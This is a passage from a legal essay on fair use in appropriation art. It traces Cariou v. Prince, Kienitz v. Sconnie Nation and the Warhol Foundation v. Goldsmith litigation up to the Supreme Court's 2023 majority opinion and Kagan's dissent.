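Patrick Cariou, a French photographer, lived for years among Rastafarians in Jamaica and published his portraits and landscapes in 2000 as *Yes Rasta*. The book sold fewer than 6,000 copies and earned less than $8,000, according to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Cariou v. Prince*. Richard Prince used the photographs in 30 works, most of which he showed in 2008 at the Gagosian Gallery in New York in a series called *Canal Zone*. In some, he painted over most of a small headshot by Cariou and surrounded it with other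 photographers' pictures. In others, he left a whole portrait easy to recognise. Eight works sold for more than $10 million and seven more were exchanged for art worth $6 million to $8 million, according to a Center for Art Law piece, also titled *Yes Rasta*, that cites the Guardian.

Prince's testimony supported a fair use defense much less than Koons's had. He testified that he tried to change other people's images into "something that's completely different", and he did not claim to be commenting on Cariou's photographs. In 2011 the trial judge, Deborah Batts, rejected his defense because she thought that a fair use had to comment on the original in some way. She found all 30 works infringing and gave Cariou the right to destroy those that had not been sold.

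The Second Circuit reversed most of that ruling. Judge Barrington Parker (2013), in *Cariou v. Prince*, held that a work need not comment on the original, or on anything else, to be fair use. He also held that an artist can qualify without explaining his purpose, because what matters is how the work appears to a "reasonable observer". As the law firm Loeb & Loeb reported in *Cariou v. Prince* (2013), Parker contrasted Cariou's "serene and deliberately composed" photographs with Prince's "crude and jarring" works. Cariou's were black and white, in a book less than a foot high, while Prince's were large collages on canvas with a different palette and composition. Parker held that 25 of the 30 works were fair use.

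He sent the other five back to the trial court because Prince had changed too little for the judges to be sure they were fair use. Center for Art Law's *Appropriate Standards in Appropriation Art* quotes the judge's finding that they were "similar in key aesthetic ways" to the photographs. In one of the five, *Graduation*, Prince pasted a guitar on to Cariou's portrait of a Rastafarian man and put coloured shapes over his eyes and mouth, but kept the man's pose and the forest setting.

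On the fourth factor, Parker thought that the two men sold to different audiences. Prince's collectors were rich and his gallery had invited film stars and musicians to the opening dinner, while Cariou had barely marketed his pictures at all. But a New York gallery owner had planned to exhibit the *Yes Rasta* photographs and dropped the idea when she heard about Prince's show. The court dismissed this evidence because she had wrongly believed that Cariou was working with Prince. That seems too quick, since she would hardly have made the mistake if Prince had not used the photographs.

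Judge Clifford Wallace, a visiting judge who dissented in part from the Second Circuit (2013) ruling, would have sent all 30 works back to Batts. He agreed that she had applied the wrong rule, but thought she should hear evidence under the right one, and said he was not "trained to make art opinions". The Supreme Court declined to take the case in November 2013. Cariou and Prince settled in 2014, before any court had ruled on the five remaining works, so none decided how little an artist could change a photograph and still win. Prince's use of other photographers' portraits led to judgments against him in 2024.

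### What artists and museums saw in the ruling

Much of the art world's support for Prince was a response to the 2011 order. In *Cariou v. Prince*, Anthony Falzone described the brief that he and his Stanford colleagues had filed for the Warhol Foundation. They argued that Batts had ignored established fair use principles and made matters worse with an injunction she had not properly weighed. The Association of Art Museum Directors also filed a brief, with the Metropolitan Museum, the Museum of Modern Art and several others. Museums had their own reasons to worry, because under Batts's order people who had already bought *Canal Zone* works could not lawfully display them. Blanch had also shown that a photographer might sue the museum as well as the artist.

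The best argument for Parker's approach is that a painting can have a meaning its painter cannot or will not put into words. Under Batts's rule, whether a picture was lawful could depend on how well its maker explained it in a deposition. Koons had won partly on a well-written affidavit, though Sack had said that artists did not need one. Art Law Report (2013), a law firm's blog, noted that it was unusual for an artist to disclaim any particular purpose, and that doing so had not defeated Prince's defence.

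But the audience a judge imagines may depend on who the artist is. In a University of Chicago Law Review essay, Gilden and Greene welcomed the move away from the artist's private intentions but worried about what would replace them. They compared Prince's case with one in which J.D. Salinger had stopped an unauthorised reworking of *The Catcher in the Rye*, and asked why Salinger's novel deserved protection while Cariou's photographs were "raw material" for a famous artist. They also asked whether a use was fair only if Anna Wintour, Brad Pitt and Beyoncé saw it.

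### Easterbrook's objection

The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, raised a more basic objection in a case about shirts mocking Paul Soglin, the mayor of Madison, Wisconsin. Soglin had attended the city's first Mifflin Street Block Party as a student in 1969 and later wanted to shut the event down. In 2012 a company called Sconnie Nation printed his face on T-shirts and tank tops with the words "Sorry for Partying". The company took the face from a portrait by Michael Kienitz on the city's website, removed the background, reduced the picture to a few flat tones and coloured it lime green. It sold 54 shirts, and Kienitz sued.

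Both sides in *Michael Kienitz v. Sconnie Nation, LLC* argued about whether the shirts were transformative, but Judge Frank Easterbrook (2014) thought this was the wrong question. He reasoned that transforming a work means making a derivative of it, so judges who ask only whether a use is transformative could override the owner's derivative work right without admitting it. He wrote that *Cariou* and the Second Circuit's earlier cases did not explain how to avoid this. Doug Lichtman (2014), a law professor at UCLA, welcomed the opinion because it gave lawyers a precedent to cite against the idea that a new meaning or a new audience is enough to make a use fair.

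David Nimmer made a related complaint in *Nimmer on Copyright*, the treatise that his father founded and that American judges often cite. He wrote that after *Cariou* the "pendulum has swung too far", and that courts were close to treating any alteration as transformative. Easterbrook feared for the derivative work right, while Nimmer wrote that the doctrine "threatens to swallow fair use", meaning that one loosely applied idea could replace the whole four-factor test. Both problems have the same practical result, which is that a photographer loses control of adaptations whenever an artist changes enough.

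Easterbrook overstated his case against *Cariou*. Parker went through all four factors, and he would have had no reason to send back five altered photographs if every alteration were fair. Still, once he had found a work transformative, he gave the other factors little weight. Matthew Sag began a blog post, *Even when Judge Easterbrook is right, he is wrong*, within minutes of reading the opinion. He thought the T-shirt was an easy case under the existing test because Sconnie Nation had turned a politician's publicity picture into a caricature of him.

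Sconnie Nation won anyway. Easterbrook asked whether the shirts were a substitute for the photograph, which would be unlawful, or a complement to it, which would not. A T-shirt was no substitute for a portrait, and Kienitz did not say that he had planned to license the picture for clothing. The company had also removed most of the photograph, leaving little except the outline of Soglin's face and a hint of his smile. Easterbrook still had some sympathy for Kienitz, because the company could have mocked the mayor with its own snapshot. He suggested that Kienitz, who promised sitters that he would license their portraits only for dignified uses, might lose future sitters, but Kienitz had not made that argument.

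His alternative test does not fully protect the derivative work right either. Sack had pointed out in 2006 that a derivative work can easily complement the original. A successful film may sell more copies of the novel, but the novelist still has the right to charge for the adaptation. Judges who use the test therefore have to ask which adaptations the owner would normally license, and for that they need the evidence about customs and prices that Blanch did not have.

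### The Second Circuit pulls back

Leval, by then a judge on the Second Circuit, wrote its 2015 opinion allowing Google to scan books and make them searchable. In it he wrote that not every change to an author's text supports fair use, and that someone who borrows a work to make a point unrelated to it "would need to show a justification". According to *What did Google Books decision do to Cariou v Prince* (2015), on the copyright blog Copyhype, the opinion eased a split between the New York and Chicago courts that had seemed likely to last.

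The court applied that requirement a year later to *Hand to God*, a Broadway play about a shy boy in small-town Texas whose hand puppet seems to come alive. To impress a girl, the boy and his puppet perform more than a minute of "Who's on First?", Abbott and Costello's baseball routine, and he tells her that he made it up. The comedians' heirs sued. The trial judge found the use highly transformative because the playwright had made old vaudeville part of a dark criticism of small-town life.

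Judge Reena Raggi (2016), in *TCA Television Corp. v. McCollum*, replied that the playwright had given the play a new message but left the routine unchanged. A court had to ask whether he had used the routine itself for a different purpose or given it a different character. Otherwise any playwright could take songs and jokes as long as the play as a whole made a different point. The plot needed the boy to lie about something, but any lie would have worked. She rejected the fair use defence, but the producers still won because the heirs could not show that they owned a valid copyright.

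The producers had relied on a broad idea of transformation, so Raggi also had to address *Cariou*. She emphasised the works in which Prince had made the photographs "barely recognizable". She wrote that the court did not need to defend *Cariou*, because the producers' argument failed even under that decision. But she acknowledged, citing Easterbrook and Nimmer, that the decision had "drawn some criticism" insofar as it might represent "the high-water mark of our court's recognition of transformative works".

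## The Prince photograph, its licence and the lower courts, 1981 to 2021

*Cariou* was still binding on judges in New York when Prince died in April 2016 and Condé Nast put one of Warhol's portraits of him on a magazine cover. Lynn Goldsmith saw the cover and recognised her own photograph in it. Her case let the Second Circuit decide how broadly *Cariou* applied. Much depended on a 1984 invoice and on how much of the photograph remained in Warhol's silkscreens.

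### The studio portrait and the invoice

In 1981 Goldsmith persuaded Newsweek to hire her to photograph Prince, then a rising musician of 23. She photographed him in concert in New York and, on 3 December, in her studio on West 36th Street. Judge Gerard Lynch summarised her testimony about the session in the Second Circuit's *Andy Warhol Found. for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2021). She arranged the lights to bring out Prince's bone structure and put eyeshadow and lip gloss on him, partly to build a rapport. He still seemed nervous, went to the green room and then left, so she got only 23 pictures, 12 in black and white. Newsweek ran one of the concert photographs and none from the studio. Goldsmith kept the copyright in all the photographs.

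She also ran a photo agency that represented more than 200 photographers. In September 1984 its staff sent Vanity Fair a black-and-white print from the studio session as a possible artist reference. Goldsmith did not choose the picture and did not know about the deal. The agency's invoice, dated 29 October, is in the Andy Warhol Foundation and Lynn Goldsmith's *Joint Appendix*, the record that the two sides filed with the Supreme Court. Vanity Fair paid $400 on these terms:

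- an artist could base one illustration on the photograph, for the November 1984 issue;
- the magazine could print the illustration once at full page and once at less than a quarter of a page;
- the licence covered only the English-language edition distributed in North America;
- the magazine had to credit Goldsmith, or pay double;
- "No other usage right granted".

In his 2019 trial court decision, *Andy Warhol Found. for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith*, Judge John Koeltl noted that the invoice did not mention Warhol or specify which photograph from the session it covered. The invoice's date, 29 October, is also odd, because the November issue must have been at the printer or on sale by then. Warhol had presumably finished his illustration before the agency sent the invoice.

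Vanity Fair printed a purple silkscreen portrait beside an article called "Purple Fame" and credited Goldsmith for the "source photograph". Warhol received a fee too, but the amount is not in the record. Goldsmith did not see the issue when it came out and did not know that Warhol had made 15 more works from her picture.

### From photograph to silkscreen

Nobody recorded exactly how Warhol made the Prince pictures. The best account is a sworn statement that Neil Printz, the editor of the Warhol catalogue, wrote for the foundation. He had examined two of the paintings and worked out the steps partly from Warhol's usual practice. Warhol did not meet Prince until 1986, and instead of a Polaroid of his own he used the print that Vanity Fair had obtained. Printz's account runs roughly as follows:

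1. Warhol cropped the photograph just below the chin, which removed Prince's neck and shoulders. His printer, Rupert Jasen Smith, enlarged the head to fill a canvas of 20 by 16 inches, nearly twice life size.
2. Smith copied the enlargement on to clear acetate in high contrast, so the shadows around the eyes became solid dark patches and the face lost much of its depth. He then transferred that image to a silkscreen.
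3. Warhol painted the canvases by hand. In four of them he traced the outline of the face from the acetate and filled it in. Only one face in the series is anything like the colour of skin. In two canvases he let an orange background run straight through the face, a description that fits Orange Prince.
4. He projected the photograph on to paper and traced the edges of the hair, eyes, moustache and lips in pencil. Smith made one of these drawings into a second screen.
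5. Smith pressed ink through the first screen on to the painted canvas, in black for some pictures and in purple, silver or red-orange for others. He then printed the traced line on top in other colours, slightly out of register, so that it looks a little like make-up.

Warhol made twelve canvases, two prints on paper and two pencil drawings. Nine of the canvases have both the photographic image and the traced line, and the other three have only the line.

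In the foundation's view, these changes gave the portraits a new subject. Printz wrote that they show a public persona rather than the young man in Goldsmith's photograph, and called the effect "spectral, dark, uncanny". He supported this with Warhol's diary entry about meeting Prince at a party, where the singer's good manners dispelled his image of "being weird". The entry suggests that Warhol thought about the difference between the star and the man, but he wrote it nearly two years after making the portraits, so it is weak evidence of what he meant by them.

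Goldsmith's lawyers pointed out that Warhol had kept the tilt of Prince's head, the fall of his hair, his pursed lips and his stare into the camera. In her counterclaim they laid Orange Prince over the photograph to show how closely the two matched.

In its complaint, the foundation compared the silkscreens with the wrong picture, a colour photograph that Goldsmith had also taken. It listed ten differences between the silkscreens and this "publicity photograph", and drew lines across the two faces to show that Prince held his head at different angles. Goldsmith pointed out the mistake in her answer. In the trial court the foundation still would not concede that Warhol had worked from her black-and-white portrait, arguing that "somehow, Warhol created" the images. It dropped that position on appeal.

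### The 2016 cover

Warhol died in 1987, and the foundation provided for in his will took over the copyright in the 16 works, which became known as the Prince Series. The foundation sold or otherwise transferred 12 of the originals between 1993 and 2004 and gave custody of the other four to the Andy Warhol Museum in 1998. It continued to license images of the series.

Prince died on 21 April 2016. Condé Nast, Vanity Fair's parent company, contacted the foundation the next day to ask about reusing the 1984 picture in a tribute magazine. When it learned that Warhol had made other pictures of Prince, it chose Orange Prince for the cover instead and bought a licence that was exclusive for three months. *The Genius of Prince* came out in May and credited the foundation but not Goldsmith.

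The fee was $10,000. The foundation stated in its court papers that $7,500 of this went to it and $2,500 to its licensing agent, the Artists Rights Society. The figure of $10,250 that sometimes appears is the amount the foundation and Goldsmith later agreed that she should receive, as stated in the Andy Warhol Foundation and Lynn Goldsmith's *Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2024). Goldsmith's lawyers also caused some confusion by describing the cover as the 1984 image in different colours. The two portraits are separate works based on the same photograph.

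People magazine paid Goldsmith $1,000 that spring to use a different photograph of Prince in its tribute issue. Time and Rolling Stone also published special editions. The Supreme Court later observed that these magazines, unlike Condé Nast's, had all used a photograph on the cover and credited the photographer.

### Why the foundation sued first

Goldsmith told the foundation in July 2016 that the cover infringed her copyright. She registered the photograph with the Copyright Office in November. According to the foundation, she demanded "a substantial sum of money" and threatened to sue.

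On 7 April 2017 the foundation asked the federal court in Manhattan for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on the parties' rights that someone facing a threatened lawsuit can seek without waiting for the other side to file. It asked the court to declare all 16 works lawful, either because they did not infringe or because they were fair use. It also argued that Goldsmith was too late, because copyright owners have three years to sue and she should have seen the November 1984 issue, so her time had run out in 1987. Warhol had since died and could not testify.

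The threat over one cover also put at risk every other licence for the series, and perhaps Warhol's other portraits from photographs. The foundation presented the suit as a defence of his legacy. Filing first also meant the case would be heard in New York, where *Cariou* was the law. The complaint quoted Judge Parker's description in *Cariou* of Warhol's Marilyns and soup cans as comments on consumer culture. But the choice of court may not have mattered much, since the foundation's office is in New York and Goldsmith could easily have sued there herself.

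The foundation accused Goldsmith of trying to "shake down" a charity. She replied that the foundation was a "money-making commercial machine" and cited its tax returns, which showed over $19 million in royalties and licence fees from 2012 to 2015. The foundation answered that it had given away tens of millions of dollars.

Goldsmith's counterclaim was much narrower than the foundation's suit because it concerned the 2016 licence. It fell within the time limit, since the licence was less than a year old when the foundation sued. She had registered the photograph only after the cover appeared, so she sought statutory damages only for later uses. She also sought legal fees for those uses and for the foundation's suit. For the cover, she could seek her actual losses and the foundation's profits, so the sum at stake was tiny compared with the cost of the litigation. She planned to give any net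 award to groups that protect photographers' rights.

### Koeltl's ruling in 2019

On 1 July 2019 Koeltl ruled for the foundation without a trial. On the first factor, he found the Prince Series transformative. Goldsmith had described Prince as "a vulnerable human being" who was uncomfortable, and Koeltl thought Warhol had turned him into an "iconic, larger-than-life figure". He also said viewers would immediately recognise each work as a Warhol rather than as a photograph of Prince. The works were commercial, but he thought their artistic value served the public.

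Koeltl decided that the second factor, the nature of the original work, favoured neither side. Goldsmith's portrait was creative and unpublished, which would normally have helped her. But her agency had already licensed it to Vanity Fair, and he thought the nature of the original mattered little once the new work was transformative.

On the third factor, he reasoned that copyright did not protect Prince's face, and that Warhol's cropping and flattening had removed nearly all the protected elements of the photograph. On the fourth, he found that Warhols and Goldsmith's photographs had different buyers, and that the silkscreens therefore could not take sales from her.

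Koeltl's ruling was a fair application of *Cariou* and followed much the same reasoning. In that case, Parker compared the works side by side, gave weight to a new aesthetic, and relied on the difference between a famous painter's customers and a little-known photographer's.

### The reversal

The Second Circuit reversed the district judge on all four fair use factors on 26 March 2021. Ten days later the Supreme Court decided *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.*, holding that Google had made fair use of Oracle's computer code in its smartphone software. The foundation asked for a rehearing, arguing that this decision refuted the Second Circuit's reasoning. Sixty law professors filed a brief supporting its petition, as did the Museum of Modern Art, the Whitney and the Guggenheim. The judges agreed to reconsider and issued an amended opinion on 24 August with the same result. They noted that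 the Supreme Court had said copyright may protect artistic works more strongly than functional ones such as software.

Lynch, who wrote both versions, did not overrule *Cariou*, which his panel had to follow. He admitted that some passages in it, read literally, supported Koeltl, but he thought Koeltl had stretched it into a rule that any new aesthetic is transformative. The court had sent five works back in 2013 even though Richard Prince had plainly given them a new look too, so there was no such rule. Most film adaptations also give a novel a new look, and their producers still have to buy the rights.

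Lynch wrote that an artist must at least do more than impose his own style on a picture that stays recognisable and keeps its essential elements. He also told judges not to act as art critics. He thought Prince's fans, looking at Goldsmith's photograph today, might well see the same icon that Koeltl saw in the Warhols. In his view, both artists had made portraits of the same man for the same overall purpose, and Warhol had mostly removed depth and added loud colours.

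He most sharply criticised Koeltl's remark that each picture was recognisably a Warhol. Counting that in favour of fair use, he wrote, would create "a celebrity-plagiarist privilege", under which the most famous artists would have the most freedom to take from others. He repeated an example from Goldsmith's lawyers, that *The Irishman* is recognisably a Martin Scorsese film but Scorsese still needed a licence for the book it was based on.

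This is a strong point against rewarding fame, but Koeltl's remark can also support the more modest idea that viewers see a different kind of picture. Lynch's test also draws judges into art criticism, because to find that Warhol had kept the "essential elements" of the photograph, he had to decide which elements were essential. He also treated the whole series alike, although some of the details he relied on, such as the glint of the studio umbrellas in Prince's eyes, are probably missing from the canvases that have only a traced outline.

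The Second Circuit's amended opinion in *The Andy Warhol Foundation for The Visual Arts, Inc. v. Lynn Goldsmith*, issued in August 2021, was more cautious than the March version. In March, Lynch had described derivative works as "specifically excluded from the scope of fair use", which was wrong because Congress made the derivative work right subject to fair use. In August he wrote instead that such works may fail to qualify as fair use. He also dropped the word "entirely" from his requirement of an "entirely distinct artistic purpose".

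The commercial nature of the use also counted against the foundation, because it had made money from the picture without paying Goldsmith the customary price. The foundation's charitable work might affect the remedy a court ordered but did not make the use fair. Lynch compared copied material to an artist's other supplies, reasoning that artists pay for paint and canvas and must also pay for another artist's expression if their own work draws its purpose and character from that expression.

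The court dealt with the second factor briefly. It held that licensing the photograph for one use on limited terms had not made it a published work, and that whether the new work was transformative could affect the factor's weight but not which side it favoured.

On the third factor, Lynch agreed that Goldsmith had no copyright in Prince's face, but she did have one in her photograph of it, and he did not accept that Warhol could remove that protection by taking out shading and contrast. The foundation had submitted other photographs of Prince to show that the pose was not unique. Lynch thought they weakened its case, because silkscreens made from any of them would have looked quite different. Some details had even become stronger in Warhol's versions. Prince's moustache is slightly lighter on one side, which is hard to see in the photograph but obvious in the black-and-white prints. Warhol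 had used this photograph because Vanity Fair sent it to him, and the foundation gave no reason why he needed it rather than another.

### Harm in two licensing markets

Lynch accepted that nobody buys an original Warhol in place of a Goldsmith print, but he found harm in two licensing markets.

One market was editorial, as Goldsmith and the foundation had both licensed pictures of Prince to magazines to go with articles about him. She had held this portrait back, but the fourth factor also covers the potential market for a work. The foundation had to show that its licences did not threaten her income, and it had offered no evidence.

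The other market was for artist references, where Lynch had to deal with the circularity objection that had helped Koons defeat Blanch. He agreed that an unpaid fee does not always count as market harm, but held that it does when the use falls within a "traditional or reasonable" market for the original. His evidence for such a market was the 1984 licence and expert testimony from Sedlik, "uncontroverted" by the foundation, that photographers generally license others to make stylised versions of their work. He reasoned that few artists would go on paying to use photographs of musicians in this way if they could do it for nothing.

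Blanch had no licence like the 1984 one. That single $400 licence is weak evidence of a whole market, but it was for exactly the kind of use in dispute.

The cover's harm to Goldsmith's editorial licensing is harder to see. Condé Nast wanted a Warhol, so it probably would not have bought her photograph if Orange Prince had been unavailable. She more plausibly lost a second reference fee, which she could have expected when someone reused her picture beyond the single issue she had licensed. Nobody established how large that fee would have been, but the $1,000 she received from People suggests that it might have been far less than the foundation's $10,000.

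Lynch also rejected the foundation's other main defence, that the works were not similar enough to infringe. The foundation had cited a case that Nike won after restaging another photographer's picture of Michael Jordan. But Warhol had copied Goldsmith's photograph itself, while Nike had taken a new one based on the same idea.

Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the opinion but wrote a short concurrence to limit its reach. Goldsmith wanted payment for licensed reproductions and made no claim against the original canvases, so the ruling did not threaten the collectors and museums that owned them. He thought that an original has value because of the artist's hand, while a reproduction on a magazine cover or a coffee mug is simply a portrait of Prince and competes with other portraits of Prince. He wrote that the balance would have changed if the foundation had refuted the evidence of lost licensing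 income. He also thought that the court would need to reassess if the dispute were over Warhol's making of the picture.

In December 2021 the foundation petitioned the Supreme Court. It challenged only the ruling on the first factor, not Lynch's findings on market harm.

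## What the Supreme Court decided in 2023, and the dissent

The Supreme Court heard the foundation's appeal on 12 October 2022 and ruled for Goldsmith on 18 May 2023, by seven votes to two. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the majority opinion, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote a dissent that Chief Justice John Roberts joined. The justices decided only the first factor, because the foundation had not appealed against the rest of Lynch's ruling.

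The foundation had asked whether a work is transformative when it conveys a different meaning or message from its source. Sotomayor answered a slightly different question, whether new expression is enough to win the first factor, and held that it may be relevant but is not enough "without more". In *U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use*, the law professor Ochoa (2023) agreed that Goldsmith deserved to win, but pointed out that Sotomayor could have called the silkscreens transformative and still held that other considerations outweighed this.

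### The test

Sotomayor did not number the steps of her test, but her reasoning runs roughly in this order:

1. Identify the particular use that the owner says infringes, and what that use is for.
2. Compare its purpose with the purpose of the original. The bigger the difference, the better for the copier.
3. Weigh the difference against the commercial nature of the use, if it is commercial.
4. Ask whether the copier had some other good reason to take from this work.

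In summary, she wrote that if the original and the new use share "the same or highly similar purposes", and the new use is commercial, the first factor will probably count against fair use, "absent some other justification for copying". But she allowed that even straight copying might be fair if a very strong showing on the fourth factor outweighed a weak one on the first.

Sotomayor compared purposes because she was worried about substitution, which she called "copyright's bête noire". A copy used for the same purpose as the original is more likely to replace it for buyers. A critic who quotes a novel in a review uses the words for a different purpose, and few people will read the review instead of the book. A use can have a different purpose even if the copier doesn't alter the work. Sotomayor cited a case in which a newspaper reprinted an unaltered photograph of a beauty queen to explain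 a dispute over whether she should lose her title. The court sided with the newspaper on the question of purpose because the photograph was itself the news.

Most copying has some further purpose and most adaptations add something, so Sotomayor treated transformation as a matter of degree. To protect the owner's right to authorise derivative works, she required a transformative use to go beyond the changes that make something a derivative work. She did not say how far beyond. Ochoa objected that any fair use of this kind cuts into the derivative work right, because Congress made that right subject to fair use. He thought she must have meant that courts should not cut into it too much, a limit that lawyers can dispute endlessly.

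Her opinion uses the word "justification" in two senses. In the broad sense, a distinct purpose is enough to justify copying, because the public gets something new and authors lose little of their incentive to create. In the narrow sense, copying is justified if it is reasonably necessary to achieve the new purpose. Parody is the standard example, and other criticism that targets a work is justified in the same way. The narrow sense matters most when the new work's purpose is close to the original's, because the copying is then harder to justify in the broad sense.

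Sotomayor distinguished necessary copying from merely helpful copying. A musician may find it helpful to sample someone else's song, or a playwright to adapt a novel, but if helpfulness were enough, nearly every unlicensed adaptation would be justified.

Ochoa read this part of the opinion as limiting fair use to works that target the original. That reading goes too far, because Sotomayor wrote in a footnote that targeting "is not always required". But she gave artists little guidance on what would suffice instead.

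### Applying it to the cover

The use at issue was the foundation's 2016 licence to Condé Nast. Goldsmith had dropped her other claims, except for a request covering similar future licences, so the Court gave no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the pictures.

Sotomayor identified the purpose of Goldsmith's photograph by looking at how photographers normally use such pictures. Magazines buy celebrity portraits to go with stories about the celebrity, as Newsweek and People had done with Goldsmith's. Photographers also sell portraits for artists to work from, as her agency had done in 1984. The 2016 magazine was a tribute to Prince full of photographs of him. Sotomayor concluded that Goldsmith's picture and Orange Prince were both "portraits of Prince used in magazines to illustrate stories about Prince". Lynch had compared them a little more broadly, as portraits of the same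 person.

She then considered describing the cover's purpose even more specifically, as showing Prince differently from how Goldsmith had. For the sake of argument, she accepted Koeltl's view that Warhol had made Prince look like an icon. But she thought that difference was too small to make a magazine cover transformative, because a human face is open to many readings. If bringing out one of them were enough, anyone could make modest changes to a portrait, sell it to a magazine to go with a story about the sitter, and claim a transformative use. This is her most convincing argument for protecting photographers. Portrait photographers sell pictures to editors who want to show people in a particular way, and a rule that excused every change of mood would leave little of that business.

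The use was clearly commercial, since the foundation had charged $10,000. Sotomayor wrote that a very different purpose can outweigh commercial use, but here the similar purpose and the fee both counted against the foundation.

The foundation still needed an independent reason for copying the photograph, and because the cover was so close to the normal use of a celebrity portrait, it needed a "particularly compelling justification". It said that Warhol's portraits comment on the dehumanising nature of celebrity. Sotomayor doubted that readers would see this on the cover of a memorial issue for a man who had just died. Even if they did, the comment had nothing to do with Goldsmith's photograph, and the foundation had never said that it did. That would have been an odd claim, since the photograph was unpublished when Warhol received it, and Goldsmith's agency had picked it, not Warhol or the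 magazine. The foundation was left with only new meaning as a justification, and Sotomayor wrote that it had to offer some reason other than "I can make it better."

### Soup cans and "Purple Rain"

Sotomayor used other works to illustrate the limits of fair use, beginning with Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans. Campbell's uses its label to sell soup, while Warhol used it to comment on consumerism, a purpose she called "orthogonal to advertising soup". He also had a reason to copy that particular label, because it was famous, mass-produced and attached to an everyday product, which was what the paintings were about. Both the purpose of the paintings and the justification for copying therefore favor fair use.

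She then imagined the foundation licensing the same paintings to a soup business as its logo. The picture and its meaning would be the same, but the use would have much the same purpose as the Campbell's label, so it might not be fair. She admitted that the example was fanciful, but it shows clearly how her test works. A court judges each use separately, so one use of a picture can be fair and another unfair.

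A commercial remix of Prince's song "Purple Rain" would not satisfy the first factor just because it had a new sound. The producers of a film or musical of Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple* would generally need a licence, even if the adaptation changed the book's meaning, added music and performances, and won awards. Sotomayor contrasted such adaptations with *The Wind Done Gone*, a novel that reworks *Gone With the Wind* to attack its romantic picture of the slave-owning South. That attack gave its author a reason to borrow from *Gone With the Wind* that someone who simply films the book does not have.

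| Use of the earlier work | Purpose compared with the original | Separate reason for copying it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soup can paintings | Almost wholly different | Yes, the label is part of the subject |
| The same paintings as a soup company's logo | Much the same | None that Sotomayor mentioned |
| Remix of "Purple Rain" | New sound is not enough | None that Sotomayor mentioned |
| Film of *The Color Purple* | New meaning is not enough | None that Sotomayor mentioned |
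| Orange Prince on the 2016 cover | Substantially the same | None beyond new meaning |

Kagan rejected the majority's distinction between Warhol's soup cans and his portrait of Prince, calling it "slicing the baloney pretty thin". She asked, in effect, why a portrait can't comment on a culture that turns people into products if a painting can comment on consumerism by copying a label. She is right that the two messages are close, but Sotomayor also compared how the works were used. Warhol's canvas would not replace the label on a tin, while Condé Nast used his portrait where a photograph of Prince could have gone.

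Sotomayor's claim that Warhol had to use his source would be weaker for some of his other portraits than for the soup cans, but stronger than it is for Prince. Warhol based his portraits of Marilyn Monroe on a studio publicity picture made for mass circulation. An artist who wants to show how studios sold Monroe to the public has a reason to use one of their publicity pictures. Goldsmith's portrait of Prince was unpublished and had played no part in making him famous.

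### Why Google had won

The foundation's best recent precedent was the Supreme Court's decision in *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021). Sun Microsystems had created Java, a programming language with a large library of ready-made tasks that programmers could call up by typing short commands. Google wanted programmers who knew Java to be able to use the same commands on Android, its smartphone system, so it copied about 11,500 lines of "declaring code", which names and organises the tasks, and wrote its own code to carry them out. The copied lines were 0.4% of the 2.86 million in Sun's library. Oracle, which had bought Sun, sued.

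Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for six justices, held that Google's use of the code was fair use. The use was commercial, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that Google had made tens of billions of dollars. Breyer thought the commercial motive was not decisive because Google had used the code, which Sun had designed for desktop and laptop computers, to create something new for smartphones.

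Sotomayor and Kagan had both joined Breyer's 2021 opinion in Google v. Oracle, but in 2023 they read it differently. Sotomayor argued that it fit her own test, because Google had taken the code into a "distinct and different" environment and had a separate reason to copy it, since programmers would otherwise have had to learn new commands. Breyer had also stressed that Google copied "only insofar as needed". Kagan pointed to his praise for Google's "highly creative and innovative" product. She noted that Google was not commenting on Sun's code, and that both companies wanted to sell platforms on which programmers could do the same tasks. Breyer had even given a painting that copies an advertising logo as an example of a work that might be fair use, plainly a reference to Warhol.

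Both readings have support in the text, but Sotomayor better explains the result. Google could explain why it needed those particular lines of code, whereas the foundation could not explain why Warhol needed that particular photograph. Google also benefited because the code was mostly functional.

Kagan's reading, however, reveals a weakness in comparing purposes, because the result depends on how specifically a judge describes them. Breyer admitted that Google had copied the code partly for the same reason that Sun had written it, to let programmers call up tasks. He thought that stopping there would leave too little room for fair use of software, so he described the purpose in more detail until the two uses differed. Sotomayor said that she was following him when she added that both pictures illustrated magazine stories. That detail made the uses more alike. Describing how each picture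 presented Prince would have made them differ again, but she decided that this counted for too little. Neither justice gave judges a rule for how specific to be, and a lawyer who gets to choose the description is much closer to winning the first factor.

### The editor and the coin

In her dissent, Kagan asked readers to imagine that they edited a magazine and had to choose between the Goldsmith photograph and the Warhol portrait for a picture of Prince. She wrote that an editor would not leave the choice to a coin flip, because the two pictures look different and convey different things about him. She concluded that an editor would not see them as substitutes.

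Sotomayor accepted that magazine editors no doubt cared which picture of Prince they got, but she rejected the dissent's argument that this made a use transformative. People, Rolling Stone and Time had all chosen different photographs for their memorial issues, some in black and white and some in colour, but every picture served the same purpose. If a buyer's preference were enough, she reasoned, every successful adaptation would qualify. The New Yorker, for example, might like an unauthorised sequel to a short story better than the original.

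Sotomayor has the stronger argument here. People buy adaptations because they want something the original does not offer, and the owner's right to license adaptations would be worth little if that difference excused the copying. But Kagan did show that the cover is unlikely to have cost Goldsmith the sale of her photograph, which is awkward for a majority so concerned with substitution. Sotomayor agreed that the two pictures were not perfect substitutes. Her argument would have been stronger if she had relied more on the reference licence. Goldsmith's agency had sold permission to print an artist's version of her picture in 1984, and the licence the foundation sold in 2016 competed directly with that.

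Kagan also wrote of the editors at Vanity Fair and Condé Nast that "they knew about the photo; but they wanted the portrait". That is true of Vanity Fair in 1984. Ochoa thought that by 2016 the people at Condé Nast and the foundation had more likely forgotten, or never known, that the portraits came from a particular photograph. The courts had no evidence that anyone in 2016 had compared the photograph with the portrait and chosen between them.

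### What Souter had written

The justices' main legal dispute was over *Campbell*, in which Souter had written that a transformative work has "a further purpose or different character" and gives the original "new expression, meaning, or message". Kagan read the second phrase to mean that a change in meaning counts under the first factor. The foundation's experts had described Warhol's change in detail and Goldsmith's side had not refuted them, so Kagan thought the first factor should have favored Warhol, though the other factors could still have outweighed it. She accused the majority of leaving the first factor "in shambles".

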